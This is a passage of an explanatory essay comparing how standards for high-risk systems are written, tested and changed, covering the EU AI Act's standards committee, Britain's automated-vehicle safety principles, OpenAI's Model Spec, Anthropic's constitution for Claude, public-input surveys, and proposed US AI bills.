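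One objection to this arrangement is that it hands value choices to a technical committee. Deciding how much risk is acceptable partly means deciding whose harm counts and how much, as Rudner and Douglas argued about scientific evidence. Even the choice of measure can determine which programs are approved. A standard based only on overall accuracy could approve a program that sends everyone to the waiting room, since most patients don't deteriorate. Measuring the share of deteriorating patients missed would expose the problem.

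Outsiders also have trouble seeing what the committee is doing. The European Trade Union Confederation notes in its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) that all ongoing standards projects are confidential, and it sends readers to their national standards bodies for details. A patients' group that wanted to comment on a draft about triage would have to start there. In January 2025, an organisation preparing a report on the process asked the Commission about the standards bodies' transparency rules and the mix of experts on JTC 21. It later complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions.

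Defenders of the system can reply that a parliament could not write test methods for every kind of high-risk program, and that the Commission still decides what to request and which standards to accept. A committee can also avoid choosing a number, for example by requiring each provider to set a limit on missed patients and justify it in writing, but then the provider makes the value judgment. Patients would have a say only if the standard required the provider to consult them, or if the hospital that bought the program consulted them.

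The work has also taken much longer than planned. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* announced an "exceptional package of measures" to speed up the drafting. The following month, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The law firm Pinsent Masons says postponing the duties was meant to give policymakers more time to produce standards, tools and guidelines. The European Parliament and the Council of Ministers have approved the delay, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products.

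Even the new dates may leave little time. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reports that several standards are expected only by April 2027, about eight months before the first deadline. The Commission is drafting interim guidelines in case the standards are late, so its officials may explain what "appropriate" and "acceptable" mean before the committee does. The postponement is good evidence that the Act relies heavily on the standards, since legislators were unwilling to enforce the duties before companies had something more specific to follow.

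### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 leaves less to technical committees, because Parliament chose the level of safety itself. Before a self-driving vehicle can use public roads, the Secretary of State for Transport must decide whether it can drive itself "safely and legally". The Act also requires the minister to prepare a statement of safety principles to guide that decision. Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), an article by a law firm, sets out the two aims that the principles must serve:

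- Authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.
- Roads in Great Britain will be safer with these vehicles than without them.

The law already uses "careful and competent" as the benchmark for judging whether a person is driving safely, as the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains. This standard is higher than average driving, since the average includes people who are drunk or texting. Waymo has published comparisons with human drivers in general, so even its very low injury rate doesn't directly show whether its cars meet Parliament's standard.

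A self-driving car can meet one of the two aims and fail the other. Suppose the people of a town drive a million miles a year and have three injury crashes, but would have only two if all of them were careful and competent. A self-driving car with 2.5 injury crashes per million miles would make the town safer if it replaced all their driving, but it would fail the first aim because careful, competent drivers would crash less often. A car with two crashes per million miles would meet the first aim. But if it made travel so convenient that people went twice as far, the town would have four crashes a year instead of three, and the car would fail the second aim.

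The first aim is also hard to measure because crash records don't show which drivers were careful and competent. A statistician who leaves out drunk and speeding drivers might arrive at two crashes per million miles, while one who also leaves out tired drivers might arrive at 1.5. A car with 1.8 crashes per million miles would pass by the first calculation but fail by the second. Parliament has chosen the aim but hasn't said whether a tired driver can count as careful.

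The government's draft statement tries to describe good driving directly. It contains ten principles, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, a ministerial statement, explains that they are based on the behaviour of careful and competent drivers and cover five themes: vehicle control, responding to hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users, and adapting to road conditions. A regulator using such principles can object to a car that drives into closed lanes even if it has never injured anyone, which was the situation California faced with Waymo. But someone has to judge whether a car has anticipated a hazard well enough, and two inspectors may disagree about that more often than about a crash rate.

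The public has had three chances to influence the statement. The government ran a call for evidence from 10 June to 1 September 2025 and summarised the responses in *Automated vehicles* (2026). The Department for Transport also explored what people think of the "careful and competent" standard through deliberative research, which gives participants time and help to think a subject through. The government then published the draft on 17 June 2026 for anyone to comment on. The consultation document, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026), says, "You do not need technical expertise."

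That consultation closed on 9 September, and the final statement should go before Parliament for approval in 2027, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026). As of December 2026, Britain has a standard in law but no approved statement of what it means in practice. Once the statement is in force, the Secretary of State will use it to authorise vehicles and then monitor them. Parliament's approval is an important safeguard because the same minister writes the principles and applies them.

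### OpenAI's Model Spec

A car only has to drive, but people ask chatbots for everything from tax advice to wedding speeches, and no legislature has defined what counts as a careful and competent answer. The companies that build chatbots have written their own descriptions of good conduct.

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes a chain of command for resolving conflicts between instructions. OpenAI's own firm rules come first, followed by the instructions of developers who build products on the model, and then those of users. No user can override the rule against helping to make a bomb, for example. Below the firm rules are defaults that people can change. The model should normally avoid insulting anyone, but it can "roast" a user who asks for it.

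A model acting on someone's behalf soon meets situations that its instructions don't cover. Suppose our traveller tells a model to book the cheapest flight to a sister's wedding, and the model finds that the traveller would miss the ceremony if that flight left late. The model could follow the instruction and accept that risk. It could instead book a more expensive flight, but it would then be spending the traveller's money on a guess about what they prefer.

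OpenAI reorganised the Spec on 29 October 2026 partly to deal with situations like this. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists five underlying values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that warns against following instructions only literally, but also against a model "substituting its own judgment" for a person's. The model may point out that a user could later regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will decide as the user's decision. By the same reasoning, it should tell the traveller about the risk of missing the wedding and ask which flight to book.

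Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, thinks the document is solid but objects that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases. The objection is fair because the five values often conflict, and the examples are one of the main ways of showing how to weigh them. For instance, people who agree that a model should be honest and minimise harm still disagree about what it should do when the honest answer will hurt.

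OpenAI argues in its March post that even a very clever model could not work out the right balance for itself, because "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make". It adds that if the only rule were to be helpful and safe, people would have nothing specific to debate, and the model would end up making the decisions. That is a good reason to write the trade-offs down, but it doesn't show that OpenAI should be the one to write them.

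Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, dozens of people have contributed text, and staff from a range of departments approve the final version. OpenAI also tests its models against the Spec using Model Spec Evals, a set of scenarios meant to cover as many of the document's statements as possible with a few examples of each. The company reports that newer models comply better, although part of the improvement comes from judging older models by rules written after their release.

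OpenAI therefore writes the standard and the tests, and does most of the checking. Because the Spec and the scenarios are public, outsiders can also run checks, and can at least tell whether a strange answer breaks OpenAI's own rules. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

### Claude's constitution

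Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its model, Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) credits Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith as lead authors, along with three other named people, "several Claude models" and many other contributors. According to The Decoder, the company also sought feedback from outside experts in law, philosophy, theology and psychology.

The constitution relies more on character than the Model Spec does. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes it as a thorough explanation of the kind of entity the company would like Claude to be, and why. Explaining the reasons for a rule is meant to help the model act sensibly in cases nobody imagined when writing it. The January 2026 text also suggests that Claude ask what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in its position, then adjust for the ways its own situation differs. This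 is close to the standard of agreement with trusted practitioners, except that the practitioner is imaginary and can't be asked to confirm the answer.

Mowshowitz thinks the October changes widened the gap between the two documents. He regrets that OpenAI removed its sections on loving humanity and being curious, which he considers more than matters of style. In the case of the traveller's flight, a model trained on either document might well ask the same question. The difference matters more when checking a model's behavior, because two readers can usually agree on whether it broke an explicit rule but may argue at length about whether it showed wisdom.

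The companies also wrote for different readers. In March, OpenAI described the Model Spec as a document mainly for people, meant to help employees, users and policymakers debate how models should behave. Anthropic wrote *Claude's Constitution* mainly for Claude, and the document is "optimized for precision over accessibility". That makes sense for a text used in training, but may discourage some of the people Claude affects from reading it.

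Anthropic calls the constitution the final authority on its vision for Claude and intends all its other guidance and training to be consistent with it. The company promises to be open about where Claude's behaviour departs from the constitution, for example in its published system cards. The constitution covers Anthropic's main general-access models but not all of its specialised ones.

Anthropic expects to revise Claude's constitution and is free to do so as it sees fit. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz suggests a modest limit. He says the company should promise always to consult Askell and the latest Claude Opus model before any change, and say publicly if it overrules either. This would make revisions more visible but give no formal role to the people who use Claude or to those affected by other people's use of it.

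### A survey of a thousand people

Both companies have experimented with asking the public. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant read 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained the ranking.

The researchers then had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. On average, participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

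The 80% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. OpenAI's discussion of limitations suggests that it compared responses in pairs, in which case a random ranking would agree half the time. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs, so 80% means the person and the model differ on about one pair in each set. OpenAI also acknowledges that it had previously trained the ranking model on human preference data, which probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that earlier training. The researchers could have estimated how much by having the same model rank the responses without the Spec.

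The researchers tried two methods of turning disagreements into proposals. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes to the Spec and tested whether they would raise agreement. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model then judged whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, for example that participants would want the model to respond to an indirect hint of suicidal intent. But no researcher could read a million people's responses.

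OpenAI adopted some of the proposals, deferred others, and rejected the rest because of principle or feasibility. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the company updated its guidelines on political content as a result. So the consultation seems to have changed the text, which many consultations don't do.

Its influence was limited in other ways, however. OpenAI chose the prompts and made the final decisions, and it didn't go back to participants to ask whether the new wording was what they had meant. Participants had to be able to read English. OpenAI also says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the chain of command. The public therefore has more influence over defaults, many of which users can already change, than over the rules that nobody outside the company can override.

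Participants judged one conversation at a time, but a response that seems harmless on its own could help someone manipulate voters if a million people requested it. A person ranking four responses probably can't see that risk, though OpenAI's staff can. A longer exercise could tell members of the public about such risks and then ask them the same question.

Anthropic's experiment went further than OpenAI's by having participants supply principles rather than react to responses that the company had prepared. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) starts from the view that developers "should not be the sole deciders" of how language models behave, and describes a process for collecting principles from the public and training a model on them. But Anthropic's 2026 constitution credits employees, Claude models and outside reviewers, and does not credit a public process of that kind.

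### Who would judge under the American bills

In the United States, three proposals before Congress in early December 2026 would take some of this judging away from the companies. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ on who would be in charge of the tests (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

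The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. The models would have to meet government safety standards. The MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would have independent verification organisations do the testing. MONITOR would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. FRONTIER contains no binding federal safety standards, so its verifiers would have less to enforce.

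Government evaluators answer to the public, but AI companies pay very well for the skills these evaluators need, and people who work inside a company every day may come to share its views. Independent organisations can specialise and compete, but if the companies choose and pay them, a strict verifier may lose business to a lenient one. None of the three proposals would have the people affected by a model judge it, although the officials involved would answer to elected politicians.

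### The arrangements side by side

The American rows describe proposals, and the British row describes how the system will work once Parliament has approved the statement.

| Arrangement | Who writes the standard | Who turns it into tests | Who checks | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | European Parliament and Council, in general terms | Experts on JTC 21, at the Commission's request | Usually the provider; national authorities can investigate | Parliament and Council for the Act; the standards bodies for the details |
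| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Parliament | The Secretary of State, through the statement of safety principles | The Secretary of State | Parliament for the Act; the minister, with Parliament's approval, for the statement |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | OpenAI staff, with some public input | OpenAI | OpenAI; outsiders can compare models with the published text | OpenAI |
| Claude's constitution | Anthropic staff, with Claude models and outside reviewers | Anthropic | Anthropic; outsiders can compare Claude with the published text | Anthropic |
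| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The government | Government evaluators | Government evaluators inside the companies | Congress and the regulator |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | The government | The regulator and independent verifiers | Independent verifiers, before the government approves a release | Congress and the regulator |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | No binding federal safety standard | The regulator and independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Congress and the regulator |
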